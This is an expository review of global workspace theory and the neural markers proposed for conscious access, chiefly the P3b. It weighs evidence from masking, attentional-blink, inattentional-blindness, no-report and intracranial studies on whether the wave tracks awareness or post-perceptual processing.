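# The P3b, late gamma synchrony and other neural markers of conscious access in global workspace theory

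## What workspace theory predicts, and how a brain marker of consciousness is tested

Global workspace theory, which comes from cognitive psychology and neuroscience, holds that a piece of information becomes conscious when many brain systems gain access to it at once, so that a person can name it, remember it and reason with it. From the late 1990s, the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned this idea into a claim about particular neurons. They and others then looked for markers, which are measurable brain events that occur when information becomes conscious. The best known is the P3b, a positive voltage wave over the central and parietal scalp that starts about 300 ms after a stimulus. Others include fast "gamma" activity and synchrony between distant brain areas. Researchers have disputed for more than a decade whether these events reflect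 consciousness itself or what people do with a stimulus after noticing it.

### From Baars's workspace to a network of neurons

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), the psychologist Bernard Baars described the mind as many specialised processors, such as one for recognising faces and another for orienting in space, that work in parallel and unconsciously. They share a small workspace, where only one coalition of processors can place its output at a time. That output is then broadcast to all the other processors, and in Baars's view the broadcast makes it conscious. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues list the systems involved, which handle memory, the senses, attention, values, motor plans and speech. Baars described the workspace without mentioning neurons, so people can ask whether a machine might fit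 his description.

An experiment with hidden digits illustrates what broadcast is supposed to add. In *Signatures of Consciousness*, a talk for a general audience, Dehaene (2009) describes how experimenters flashed a digit and covered it with a second image, so that participants said they had seen nothing. Participants were about 60 percent correct when guessing whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, where chance was 50, and about 40 percent correct when naming it, where chance was 25. But when they had to add two to the digit and then compare the sum with five, they performed at chance. Some information about the digit had reached the brain, but participants could not use the result of one step as the input to the next. Dehaene's explanation is that passing a result between steps requires the workspace.

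Baars tied the workspace to the reticular-thalamic activating system, the deep structures that keep the cortex awake. Mashour and colleagues object that this confuses how awake a person is with what the person is conscious of. The global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux set out in 1998, instead ties the workspace to cortical neurons with long axons that connect distant areas in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in prefrontal cortex, but the network also includes parietal and cingulate cortex, and the theory does not hold that any single area produces consciousness.

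The theory's most testable idea came from computer simulations. In one from 2003, a stimulus sends a quick wave of excitation up through four levels of simulated cortex, and the wave grows steadily with the strength of the stimulus. Slower connections carry signals back down. If the upward wave is strong enough, these signals amplify the activity that produced them, and the whole loop jumps to a high, self-sustaining level of activity. Otherwise the activity dies away. The theorists call the jump *ignition* and identify it with conscious access, the entry of information into the workspace. Near the threshold, the same stimulus should therefore produce a large late response on some presentations and hardly any on others. Because the active workspace neurons inhibit the rest, a second stimulus that arrives during ignition should enter the workspace late or go unseen.

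A stimulus can therefore fail to enter the workspace for different reasons. The theorists call it subliminal if it is too weak to trigger ignition, and preconscious if it is strong enough but arrives while attention is elsewhere. Dehaene (2026) keeps this scheme in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a lecture at the Collège de France, and acknowledges that the preconscious category remains controversial.

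### The four markers

Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014) names four "signatures" of conscious access. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, and Wajnerman Paz (2022), in *The global neuronal workspace as a broadcasting network*, both summarise them:

1. *Sudden spread.* Activity gathers strength as it moves forward through the cortex, like an avalanche, and around 300 ms it takes in parietal and prefrontal areas.
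2. *A late slow wave.* On the scalp this is the P3b. Many papers write P3 or P300, a broader label that also covers an earlier, more frontal wave.
3. *Late gamma activity.* Oscillations above roughly 30 Hz increase in the ignited areas during the same period.
4. *Long-distance synchrony.* The oscillations of distant areas take up a stable timing relation (phase synchrony).

The last marker is based on a hypothesis by the neuroscientist Pascal Fries. A group of neurons alternates between being easier and harder to excite. Signals that consistently arrive when the group is easier to excite have more effect than signals that arrive at random times. Two areas that oscillate in step can therefore communicate better, so a network that broadcasts information should show a lot of synchrony.

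The four markers are not equally central to the theory. Sudden spread is more or less ignition itself, and the 2003 simulations also produced gamma activity and synchrony. The P3b is included mainly because experiments repeatedly found it. Mashour and colleagues note that an earlier review by Dehaene and Changeux identified it as the most consistent correlate of ignition on the scalp. GNWT could still be correct without the P3b, but hardly without ignition. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene places the synchrony marker in the beta band, which is slower than gamma, instead of in the gamma band.

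Wajnerman Paz raises a different problem. In a broadcast, a message from one source reaches every other member of a network. But a network could also gather messages from everywhere at a single point, or let every member exchange messages with every other. Distant areas would communicate intensively in all three cases, and the four markers would look much the same. So even a marker that passed every test would support the idea that consciousness involves large-scale communication without showing that the communication is a broadcast. Showing that would require establishing which area sends, which areas receive, and in what order.

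### What the instruments pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage with electrodes on the scalp. Single trials are noisy, so researchers usually average many of them. The average voltage change after a stimulus is called an event-related potential (ERP), and the P3b is one example. EEG tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it poorly, because different patterns of cortical activity can produce the same pattern on the scalp. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) note that the head also scatters the signal and artefacts obscure the high frequencies, which makes EEG a weak tool for measuring gamma activity.

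Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields produced by the same activity, with the same fine timing. It is relatively insensitive to currents that point straight out towards the skull and, like EEG, it is poor at detecting activity deep in the brain.

Intracranial recording uses electrodes on or inside the brain. Surgeons place them in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find the source of the seizures, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments. An ordinary contact picks up activity from about 3–5 mm of cortex, with a signal-to-noise ratio ten to a hundred times better than on the scalp. It can also record high gamma activity, which tracks the firing of nearby neurons. But surgeons choose the electrode sites for clinical reasons, so occipital and parietal cortex often get few electrodes and some regions get none. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious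 Access*, an early study from Dehaene's group, the evidence about the frontal lobes came from 19 electrodes.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, covers the whole brain and locates activity well. But it is too slow to separate an event at 200 ms from one at 400 ms, and most of the dispute about the P3b is about timing differences of that kind.

### Same stimulus, seen and unseen

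Most of the evidence for the markers comes from the contrastive method, in which experimenters hold the stimulus as constant as possible, let awareness vary, and compare the brain's responses. Masking is a common way to do this. In Dehaene's example from 2009, people easily read a word that appears for about 30 ms. If a string of letters follows in the same place within about 50 ms, they see only the string. With a slightly longer delay they see the word, and at an intermediate delay they see it about half the time. The experimenter asks on each trial whether the participant saw the word, then subtracts the average brain response to unseen words from the average response to seen ones.

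If the delay differs between seen and unseen trials, it may account for part of the result. Stockart and colleagues note that the field has therefore moved towards stimuli at the threshold of visibility, where the display stays identical and only the report changes.

Even then, Aru, Bachmann and colleagues argued in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (2012), the subtraction mixes the neural basis of the experience with its prerequisites and consequences. *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) drew the same distinction. Alpha waves, a rhythm of about 10 Hz, provide an example of a prerequisite. Their phase just before a faint stimulus helps determine whether a person will see it. When researchers stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse, the chance that people saw a flash of light differed by 15 percent between opposite phases. Because this phase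 occurs before the stimulus, it cannot be part of the experience of the stimulus.

Aru and colleagues cite neurons in the medial temporal lobe as an example of activity that is a consequence of consciousness. These neurons fire when a patient recognises a picture but not when the same picture goes unseen, so reliably that their firing alone distinguishes the two kinds of trial. People who have lost this region still see from moment to moment, though they cannot form lasting memories of what they saw. The firing therefore seems to play no part in producing consciousness, even though it correlates with it almost perfectly.

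People also do better on tasks when they consciously see the stimuli. Aru and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Lau and Passingham that kept performance equal so that only subjective experience varied. The difference in brain activity, which usually extends over frontal and parietal cortex, was then limited to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

This criticism is especially awkward for workspace theory. Any effects of consciousness will show up in the contrast, and according to GNWT these effects are extensive, since consciousness opens the way to memory, speech and planning. The theory must therefore distinguish gaining access to information from using it. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, another lecture from the same course, concedes that Aru and colleagues were "completely right" about reports and makes this distinction.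 In his account, minimal conscious access requires only a brief ignition, which "conscious processing" prolongs when there is something to do. The distinction is sensible but also convenient, since a marker that disappears along with the task can now count as a marker of processing. Supporting it requires evidence of ignition in people who see a stimulus and have no use for it.

### Taking the report away

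No-report paradigms, in which researchers infer awareness without asking participants to report each stimulus, are meant to supply that evidence. *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) argued for them on the grounds that requiring reports had biased the search for the neural basis of consciousness. Stockart and colleagues distinguish three strategies.

One test for a marker of awareness uses inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while busy with something else. In phase 1, participants work on a task while unexpected shapes appear in the display. The experimenter then tells them about the shapes. In phase 2, they repeat the task with no reason to respond to the shapes, and in phase 3 their task is to respond to them. A marker of awareness should be absent in phase 1 and present in both later phases. A marker that appears only in phase 3 probably reflects the task rather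 than awareness. The test is weakest in phase 2, because participants who know about the shapes may still not see them every time.

Another strategy is to infer awareness from the eyes. In binocular rivalry, if one eye is shown a grating drifting left and the other a grating drifting right, people see one at a time, and a reflexive eye movement follows the one they currently see. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* discusses an fMRI study that used this reflex in place of button presses and found that nearly all of the frontal activity tied to the rivalry disappeared. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* applied the approach to faces that people saw about half the time. Participants reported only the faces in certain parts of the screen, and the study used changes in the pupils and eye movements to classify the others as seen or unseen.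 This classification depends on earlier trials with reports and will sometimes be wrong.

The remaining strategy presents stimuli at several intensities, some below and some above the threshold, and assumes that people see the stronger ones more often. The physical stimulus then varies along with awareness, so the result means little without a comparison to a condition in which people report what they see.

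All of these designs depend on null results. A brain response that seems to vanish along with the report may have reflected the report, or it may still be there but be too small or brief for the instrument to detect. The two conditions may also differ in something besides the report. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, give an example from monkeys that watched a red disc vanish from view when moving dots appeared. Activity between 9 and 30 Hz in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, fell in the monkeys that reported the disappearance but not in passive viewing. However, the reporting monkeys saw ambiguous displays, which made the disc vanish only about half the time, while the passive condition used displays with a predictable outcome. The ambiguity might explain the difference in activity just as well as the report does.

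Duman and colleagues also doubt that people without a task just keep looking, because they daydream. A no-report condition might then measure mind-wandering. They conclude that no-report designs are no less problematic than the report designs they replace. That seems too strong when researchers run both kinds and compare them, since the two have different faults.

### Access and experience

How much these experiments can settle depends on what one takes consciousness to be. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, report and action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, the subjective quality of an experience. In his 2009 talk, Dehaene pointed out to his audience the red labels on the bottles on the table, which had been in view from the start. According to workspace theory, people who had not attended to the labels had not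 been conscious of them. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme allow that these people may have had an experience of red that was not yet available for report.

If Block and Lamme are right, a marker could track access without error and still miss experiences that never reach the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache disagree, because they hold that global availability *is* what we experience as a conscious state. It will be hard to settle this dispute with data alone because, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* explains, the best evidence about someone's experience is what the person reports, and reporting already requires access. GNWT is a theory of conscious access, so researchers can test its markers without first resolving the argument with Block.

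### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

Let *C* stand for a person's awareness of a stimulus and *M* for a marker such as the P3b. The marker is *necessary* if *C* never occurs without *M*, so a single secure case of a seen stimulus with no P3b would refute the claim. It is *sufficient* if *M* never occurs without *C*, and here the counterexample would be a P3b to a stimulus that the person truly did not see. It is merely *correlated* if it is more common with awareness than without:

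P(*M* | *C*) > P(*M* | not *C*)

A correlated marker can still be useful, but how useful depends partly on how often people see the stimuli. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wave follows 90 percent of seen stimuli and 10 percent of unseen ones. If people see half of all stimuli, the probability that a stimulus followed by the wave was seen is 90 percent. That probability falls to 50 percent if people see only one stimulus in ten.

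Researchers also use "sufficient" in a stronger sense. They define the neural correlate of consciousness as the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for a particular experience, so producing those events artificially would produce the experience, provided the brain was in a suitable general state. A good marker need not meet that standard. The firing of the medial temporal neurons is excellent evidence that a patient recognised a picture, even though the patient could have seen it without those neurons.

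These definitions suit *content-specific* markers, which indicate whether a person is conscious of a particular thing. A *state-level* marker indicates whether a person is conscious at all, rather than, for example, in a coma or under general anaesthesia. Someone who is conscious of a sound must be conscious, but a patient who shows no P3b to a sound may be either unconscious or awake and thinking about something else.

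## The case for the P3b as a marker of conscious access

Psychologists had studied the P3b for decades before workspace theorists proposed it as a marker of conscious access. Samuel Sutton and colleagues described the wave in 1965, and much of the later work used the oddball task, in which a participant counts the occasional high tones in a long series of low ones. Each high tone produces a P3b, which is larger when high tones are rarer and comes later when the tones are hard to tell apart. The wave shrinks or disappears if the participant reads a book and ignores the tones. A common interpretation was that the P3b occurs when people revise their expectations about what is happening around them.

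An unexpected sound unrelated to the task, such as a dog's bark, produces the P3a, a wave that is earlier and more frontal than the P3b. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, attribute the P3a to an automatic capture of attention that can happen without consciousness, so they treat the P3b rather than the P3a as a marker of conscious access.

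People in an oddball task hear the frequent low tones as clearly as the rare high ones, yet the low tones produce only a small P3b. The size of the P3b therefore depends on more than whether someone hears the stimulus. To use it as a marker of conscious access, researchers had to show that it also follows awareness when the stimulus's rarity and importance to the task stay the same. Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene tried to show this in 2005 with words that people sometimes miss. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, tried to show it with masked digits.

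### How researchers measure the wave

A more recent experiment shows the usual procedure. In *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception*, Boncompte and Cosmelli (2018) asked 15 participants to look for a small dot that drifted downwards for 100 ms on a screen full of flickering dots. They adjusted the number of flickering dots individually so that each participant would notice about half the targets. After discarding trials with artefacts such as eye movements, they had about 130 seen and 130 unseen trials per person. They set the average voltage in the 50 ms before the target to zero and averaged the trials of each kind. They measured the P3b as the mean voltage between 400 and 500 ms at Pz, an electrode on the midline above the parietal lobe.

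Averaging works because brain activity unrelated to the target differs randomly from trial to trial. If this activity has a standard deviation of σ microvolts on single trials, it contributes about σ/√*N* to the average of *N* trials. With 130 trials, background activity of 10 microvolts shrinks to about 0.9, which is small enough for a wave of a few microvolts to stand out. But a wave that is small in the average may have been small on every trial, large on a few trials and absent on the rest, or large on every trial but starting at different moments, so that averaging smeared it out.

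Boncompte and Cosmelli found a larger P3b for seen targets than for unseen ones, and the difference appeared consistently in individual participants. However, the voltage at Pz drifted negative while participants waited for the target, and it drifted further on trials where they then saw it. Setting the voltage just before the target to zero can make the recovery from this drift look like a positive wave. Part of the difference may therefore have begun before the target appeared.

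### Missing a word during the attentional blink

People attending to one target often miss a second that follows within a few hundred milliseconds, an effect called the attentional blink. It suits the contrastive method because people sometimes see and sometimes miss the same stimulus at the same delay.

Dehaene (2026) still teaches the 2005 experiment in his lectures. Participants watched a rapid stream of mostly meaningless letter strings. The stream contained a target string such as OXXO and, three or eight screens later, a number word such as CINQ (French for "five"). Participants answered a question about the target string and rated how visible the number word had been. Most ratings fell near one end of the scale or the other, either "nothing" or full visibility.

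When the number word followed after 258 ms, within the attentional blink, the researchers could compare the brain's responses to seen and unseen words. The first visual waves, the P1 and N1, were the same for both, so the visual cortex had begun to process the unseen words normally. The responses diverged sharply at about 270 ms. After that, according to Dehaene and Changeux, the P3a and P3b occurred almost exclusively for seen words.

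Del Cul and colleagues also describe an intermediate period of divergence between 170 and 300 ms, so the responses to seen and unseen words did not separate sharply at 270 ms. The N2, a negative wave in that period, was also larger for seen words. Other researchers regard a negative difference of this kind, called the visual awareness negativity (VAN), as the better marker. It typically appears over the back of the head from about 200 ms. Dehaene and Changeux reply that several experiments did not find the VAN, though they concede that those experiments may have missed it. They also argue that it only slightly modifies a response that unseen stimuli also produce. In their view, it reflects differences in the sensory evidence that help a stimulus to become conscious.

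A variant of the task also supports the P3b as a marker of access. If no mask follows the second stimulus, people still perceive it, but late, and the P3b is late too. However, people also respond late, so the timing alone cannot show whether the P3b reflects seeing the stimulus or responding to it.

### Digits behind a mask

The blink experiment compared two states, seen and unseen, whereas Del Cul and colleagues moved a stimulus across the threshold of visibility in small steps. Twelve participants saw a digit for 16 ms near the centre of the screen. A mask of four letters appeared around the digit's position 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms after the digit's onset. On some trials the mask appeared alone. After an 800 ms wait, participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

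Most ratings again fell near one end of the scale or the other. The proportion of digits that participants rated as seen followed an S-shaped curve that was low at the shortest delays, rose steeply between 33 and 66 ms, and then levelled off. The midpoint of the rise was at 44 ms on average. Accuracy in comparing the digit with five followed a similar curve, with a midpoint at 41 ms.

To isolate the response to the digit, the researchers had to remove the response to the mask. They aligned all trials on the onset of the mask, subtracted the average response to the mask alone, and realigned the result on the onset of the digit. The subtraction was imperfect because the brain's response to the mask also depended on the delay between digit and mask, but the remaining waves were easy to assign to one or the other by their timing.

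If a wave corresponds to conscious access, its amplitude *A* should rise most steeply where visibility does. The researchers therefore tested whether

*A*(66) − *A*(33) > [*A*(33) − *A*(16)] + [*A*(83) − *A*(66)]

where the numbers are delays in milliseconds. Both sides cover about 33 ms of delay in total, so a wave that grew in a straight line would make them nearly equal. An S-shaped wave makes the left side larger.

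The earliest visual wave and the N1 hardly changed with the delay. Other waves before 270 ms, including the N2, grew as the delay increased, but only the P3 (the study's name for the P3b) passed the test for an S shape. The P3 was also more S-shaped than the N2 in a direct comparison (*p* = 0.021).

The researchers then held the delay at 50 ms and compared seen with unseen trials. Three participants had too few trials of one kind, which left nine. Only the P3 differed significantly between seen and unseen trials. The difference began at about 270 ms, as in the blink experiment. The N2 had differed between seen and unseen words during the blink, but it did not differ significantly between seen and unseen digits here. With nine participants, a modest difference in the N2 could easily have gone undetected.

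An experiment on metacontrast masking, another kind of masking, strengthens the case. Here visibility can fall and then rise again as the delay between target and mask increases, so a wave that only grows with the delay will not match it. Del Cul and colleagues cite an MEG study by van Aalderen-Smeets and colleagues in which brain activity followed this U-shaped curve only from 290 to 390 ms. A control mask that did not hide the target produced no such curve.

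Del Cul and colleagues also estimated where in the brain the late wave came from. Their model showed a sudden burst of activity in the lower frontal cortex from about 300 ms, together with renewed activity in the visual areas that had responded earlier. GNWT predicts this pattern for ignition. However, these locations are the least certain part of the result, since scalp recordings locate activity poorly, and the researchers advised caution.

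At the 50 ms delay, unseen digits produced a larger P3 than the mask alone, though a smaller one than seen digits did. Del Cul and colleagues regard this as a weak response that dies out without igniting the workspace. In a 2026 lecture, *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, Dehaene says that the all-or-none separation holds "only in first approximation". An unseen stimulus, he says, may pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, but with less amplitude and for less time. If so, using the P3b as a marker requires a threshold amplitude, and no experiment described here provides one that would apply to other people and tasks.

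The statistical evidence was also modest. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged that the P3 result could be a false positive because they had made many comparisons. They thought this unlikely, since two separate analyses agreed and the theory had predicted the result. An S-shaped average is weaker evidence for ignition than it looks, because a response that grows smoothly but steeply on every trial would produce the same shape.

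### Why a broadcast should look positive

It is not obvious that ignition should produce a *positive* wave. When signals from distant areas excite cortical neurons through their upper branches, the voltage at the cortical surface above them becomes negative, so one might expect a large network of excited neurons to produce a negative wave on the scalp.

Dehaene and Changeux explain the P3b's positive sign by inhibition, as Rockstroh and colleagues had in 1992. The active neurons that represent the conscious content create patches of negative voltage. But they also suppress the many workspace neurons that represent something else, and this widespread suppression makes the surface positive. Since the suppressed neurons far outnumber the active ones, the positive voltage dominates on the scalp. On this account, the P3b mostly reflects the suppression of content that the person is not conscious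 of at that moment.

The account predicts negative voltages over the areas that represent the conscious content. To support this, Dehaene and Changeux cite a memory experiment by Vogel and Machizawa (2004), in which participants memorised items on one side of a display. All the displays produced a broad P3b. The researchers then compared the two halves of the head and found a negative voltage over the parietal cortex opposite the memorised items, where the brain represents that side of space.

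That result fits the prediction, but we learn little from it about the P3b, because comparing the two halves of the head cancels whatever they have in common, including most of the P3b. The experiment therefore supports the claim about active neurons but leaves open whether inhibition produces the positive wave. In his lecture on ignition, Dehaene describes an fMRI study by Levinson and colleagues (2021) in which recognising a faint picture reduced activity in the default-mode network, a set of areas most active when people have no external task. But fMRI is too slow to show whether the reduction coincided with a P3b. A proper test would record excited and inhibited neurons in many areas while measuring the P3b on the scalp. Until someone does this, the inhibition account is a plausible explanation of a wave that psychologists already knew about, rather than a successful prediction.

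### Recording from the scalp and inside the brain together

Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, looked for the origin of the late wave more directly. They analysed recordings from ten epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains and a few on their scalps. A faint tilted grating appeared for 16 ms, at a contrast that made it visible about half the time. After a delay of about half a second, the patients reported which way it tilted and whether they had seen it.

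Each patient had only four to seven usable scalp electrodes, so the researchers pooled all the trials as if they came from one "virtual participant", with 1,128 seen and 1,241 unseen trials at the frontal electrodes. Seen gratings produced a more positive voltage there than unseen ones between about 360 and 500 ms. Pooling makes the most of scarce data, but the result is stronger evidence about these ten patients than about anyone else.

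The researchers measured high gamma activity inside the brain and clustered the recording sites by how that activity changed over time. One cluster, the "Visual cluster", responded early and briefly, and its activity differed between seen and unseen trials from 120 to 340 ms. Another, the "Accumulation cluster", built up gradually, mainly in frontal and parietal areas of the right hemisphere, and its activity differed between seen and unseen trials from 230 to 490 ms. When the researchers used both clusters to predict the difference between seen and unseen trials on the scalp, the Accumulation cluster contributed more at all four frontal electrodes.

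This links the late scalp wave to late activity in the networks that GNWT emphasises. However, timing could account for much of the link. The scalp difference began at about 360 ms, after the difference in the Visual cluster had ended, so the Accumulation cluster was bound to predict it better. Activity in both clusters differed between seen and unseen gratings, and the analysis cannot show which cluster made the patients conscious of the gratings.

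The scalp wave also may not have been a P3b. None of the patients had scalp electrodes over parietal cortex, where the P3b is largest, and a frontal positive wave might be a P3a. Lozito and colleagues favour the P3b because the wave came late, but they acknowledge that they could not confirm this with the electrodes they had. They also kept all unseen trials but only those seen trials in which the patient had judged the tilt correctly, so the two sets of trials differed in accuracy as well as awareness.

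### Every stimulus mattered to the task

In all of these experiments, participants were looking for the critical stimulus and had to report on it. In the motion experiment they pressed a button if they saw the dot and did nothing if they missed it. They took 620 ms on average to respond, so the P3b at 400 to 500 ms came while they were deciding and preparing to press.

The workspace theorists' own experiments were better controlled. Participants answered the same questions whether or not they had seen the word or digit, and those in the masking experiment had to wait before responding. Dehaene and Changeux therefore argued that post-perceptual processing, what the brain does with a percept after it becomes conscious, could not easily explain the P3b. They also cited Lamy and colleagues (2009), who compared only trials on which participants had correctly located a masked stimulus. The P3b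 was still larger when participants said they had seen the stimulus.

But people asked the same questions can still do different things. Someone who sees a 9 can compare it with five, decide on an answer, feel confident and hold the answer in memory until they respond. Someone who sees only the mask has to guess. Analysing only correct answers does not remove this difference, because some of them are lucky guesses. The P3b could therefore reflect the decision, the confidence or the memory, all of which normally follow from seeing the stimulus.

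Del Cul and colleagues recognised in 2007 that an experiment without overt reports might reveal conscious perception without such widespread late activity. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene acknowledges that the P3 was absent when people listened to sounds without a task. He now looks for ignition in how much the late response varies from trial to trial.

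## Seen stimuli that produce no P3b

If the P3b is necessary for awareness, it should follow every stimulus a person sees, even one they have no reason to care about. The experiments with words, digits and dots could not test this. Since 2012, several laboratories have shown people plainly visible stimuli that were irrelevant to their task. In most of these experiments, the P3b shrank sharply or disappeared. How much this counts against the P3b depends on whether people actually saw the irrelevant stimuli and how small a wave the recordings could detect.

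### Shapes and faces that people had no reason to look for

Pitts, Martinez and Hillyard (2012) combined EEG with the three-phase test based on inattentional blindness. Participants watched a grid of short lines that kept changing direction. On some changes, lines in the middle of the grid formed a square for 300 ms. Phase 1 lasted about ten minutes and contained more than 200 squares, yet about half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed none. In phase 2 everyone knew about the squares, but the squares were still irrelevant to their task. In phase 3 they had to distinguish the squares from a rarer shape and respond to that shape.

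All participants went through the phases in the same order, so fatigue or familiarity could have changed the brain's responses. To allow for this, the researchers compared responses to squares with responses to random line patterns within each phase before they compared the phases. Participants never had to press a button for a square, even in phase 3, so preparing a movement could not have produced the late wave.

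In phase 2, the squares produced the visual awareness negativity (VAN) at about 200–300 ms, and no detectable difference after that. The P3b appeared only in phase 3. People who had noticed the squares unprompted in phase 1 already showed the VAN then. *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm* (Shafto and Pitts, 2015) replaced the squares with line drawings of faces and again found the VAN in phases 2 and 3 but the P3b only in phase 3. Pitts et al. (2014) examined gamma activity in the same kind of design and found that it also appeared only when the stimuli mattered to the task.

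Boncompte and Cosmelli object that the evidence of awareness is weak. Participants filled in a questionnaire after a block of 600 trials, so they were recalling irrelevant stimuli that had appeared, on average, more than five minutes earlier. They may have seen a few squares and generalised from those. Many participants did describe "not being able to avoid noticing the stimuli" once they knew about them, but this description also relied on their memory of the whole block.

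Schlossmacher, Dellert and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Awareness and Task Relevance on Early and Late ERPs*, ran a related experiment that added surprise, which normally makes a P3b large. They had 52 usable participants. Twelve red dots circled in front of the grid, and in phases A and B participants watched for a dot to dim. Behind the dots, the same shape appeared four to eight times in a row before another replaced it. In phase A, 22 participants noticed shapes and 30 did not. In phase B everyone noticed them, and 40 also noticed that the shapes came in runs. In phase C participants had to detect when the shapes were missing. Half the participants did phase C before phase B, so the order of the phases could not easily explain the results.

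When the 30 "blind" participants became aware of the shapes, their VAN grew (*d* = −0.56) but their P3 did not change significantly. This comparison used repeated shapes, which should produce only a small P3b anyway, as frequent tones do in an oddball task. The responses to new shapes are more informative. In phase C, a new shape produced a larger P3 than a repeated one from 300 to 600 ms (*d* = 0.48). Phase B showed no such effect, even among people who had noticed the runs.

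A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small, so Schlossmacher and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data from phase B were 4.6 times more probable if a new shape had no effect on the P3 than if it had one. This is moderate evidence, and it comes from electrodes over the front and centre of the head, whereas the P3b is largest further back.

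### Awareness and relevance in one experiment

The inattentional-blindness experiments include no stimulus that people are looking for but do not see. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting*, used masking to produce all four combinations of seen or unseen and relevant or irrelevant. A pattern of lines contained either a square or four red lines, and a new random pattern replaced it after 16 or 300 ms. Participants looked for a diamond in some blocks, which made shape relevant and colour irrelevant, and for three red lines in others, which did the reverse. The researchers analysed only the squares and the sets of four red lines, which never required a response.

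In a test after the recording, participants detected about 98 percent of the 300 ms stimuli and none of the 16 ms stimuli. The researchers had excluded five people who detected even one of the brief stimuli, and three more because of artefacts, which left 18. To remove the response to the mask, they subtracted the response to random patterns with the same timing. The waves that remained for the 300 ms stimuli, in microvolts, were:

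| Wave | Seen and relevant | Seen but irrelevant | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, shapes | −3.19 | −1.58 | 50% |
| VAN, colours | −5.77 | −3.56 | 62% |
| P3b, shapes | 7.72 | not significant | – |
| P3b, colours | 8.28 | 1.73 | 21% |

The shape result is consistent with the view that awareness does not require a P3b. The colour result is less clear, because irrelevant red lines did produce a P3b, though only about a fifth as large as when they were relevant. Pitts and colleagues conclude that the P3b does not consistently accompany awareness, partly because red lines that participants did not report seeing also produced a small one. But they accept that irrelevant shapes may have produced a P3b too small to reach statistical significance. A workspace theorist could therefore argue that seen stimuli normally produce a P3b, as the colours did, and that the P3b for shapes was too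 weak to detect.

Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, varied whether stimuli were visible and had observers report what they saw on only half of the trials. Visible stimuli produced a robust P3b when observers reported and no P3b when they did not.

### Checking awareness on every trial

In the experiments described so far, the researchers did not ask participants about individual irrelevant stimuli, so they had to assume that people saw them. In *Neural correlates of consciousness in an attentional blink paradigm*, Dellert, Krebs and colleagues (2022) asked 38 participants on every trial whether they had seen the second target. They used the attentional blink, which had supplied some of the most influential evidence for the P3b, but left out the usual question about what the target was. Participants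 could not know in advance whether the target would be relevant. Seen targets produced a larger VAN than unseen ones, but not a larger P3b.

This result is harder for workspace theory to explain than a missing P3b in phase 2 of an inattentional-blindness experiment, because people who correctly say they saw a target must have had access to something about it. So the P3b can fail to distinguish seen from unseen stimuli even when people do report. Most of the decision-making had disappeared from the task, which suggests that the P3b in the earlier blink experiments depended on decisions about the target.

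Seen targets could still have produced a P3b, even though it was no larger than the one for unseen targets. If participants had to make some judgement on every trial, both kinds of target might have produced equal P3bs. The P3b would then not distinguish seen from unseen targets, but it could still be necessary for awareness.

*Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) used participants' eyes to classify faces as seen or unseen, and also sorted individual trials. In EEG recordings from 65 people, the VAN (175 to 225 ms) was larger for seen faces than for unseen ones, and the size of this difference did not change significantly with whether participants had to report the faces. The P3 (350 to 650 ms) depended strongly on whether they had to report them.

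Misclassification alone is a poor explanation of the change in the P3. Misclassifying trials reduces every difference between the two groups of trials, so it might have made a real P3 difference look small, but it would also have reduced the VAN, which was still present.

### Touch gives a different answer

In *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, Giorgi, Bonomi and colleagues (2025) set out to show that the P3b to touch also disappears without a report. They gave 30 people brief electrical pulses at the wrist. The weaker pulses were 10 percent above the weakest level each person could feel, and the stronger ones 10 percent above the level that made the thumb twitch. Participants first felt the pulses passively. Later they received series of pulses and flashes and counted one or the other.

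The pulses produced a larger P3b when participants counted them than when they felt them passively. When participants counted flashes instead, the response to the pulses did not differ significantly from the passive condition, even though participants still kept a count and reported it afterwards. So having a task and making a report did not enlarge the P3b to the pulses unless the pulses were relevant to the task.

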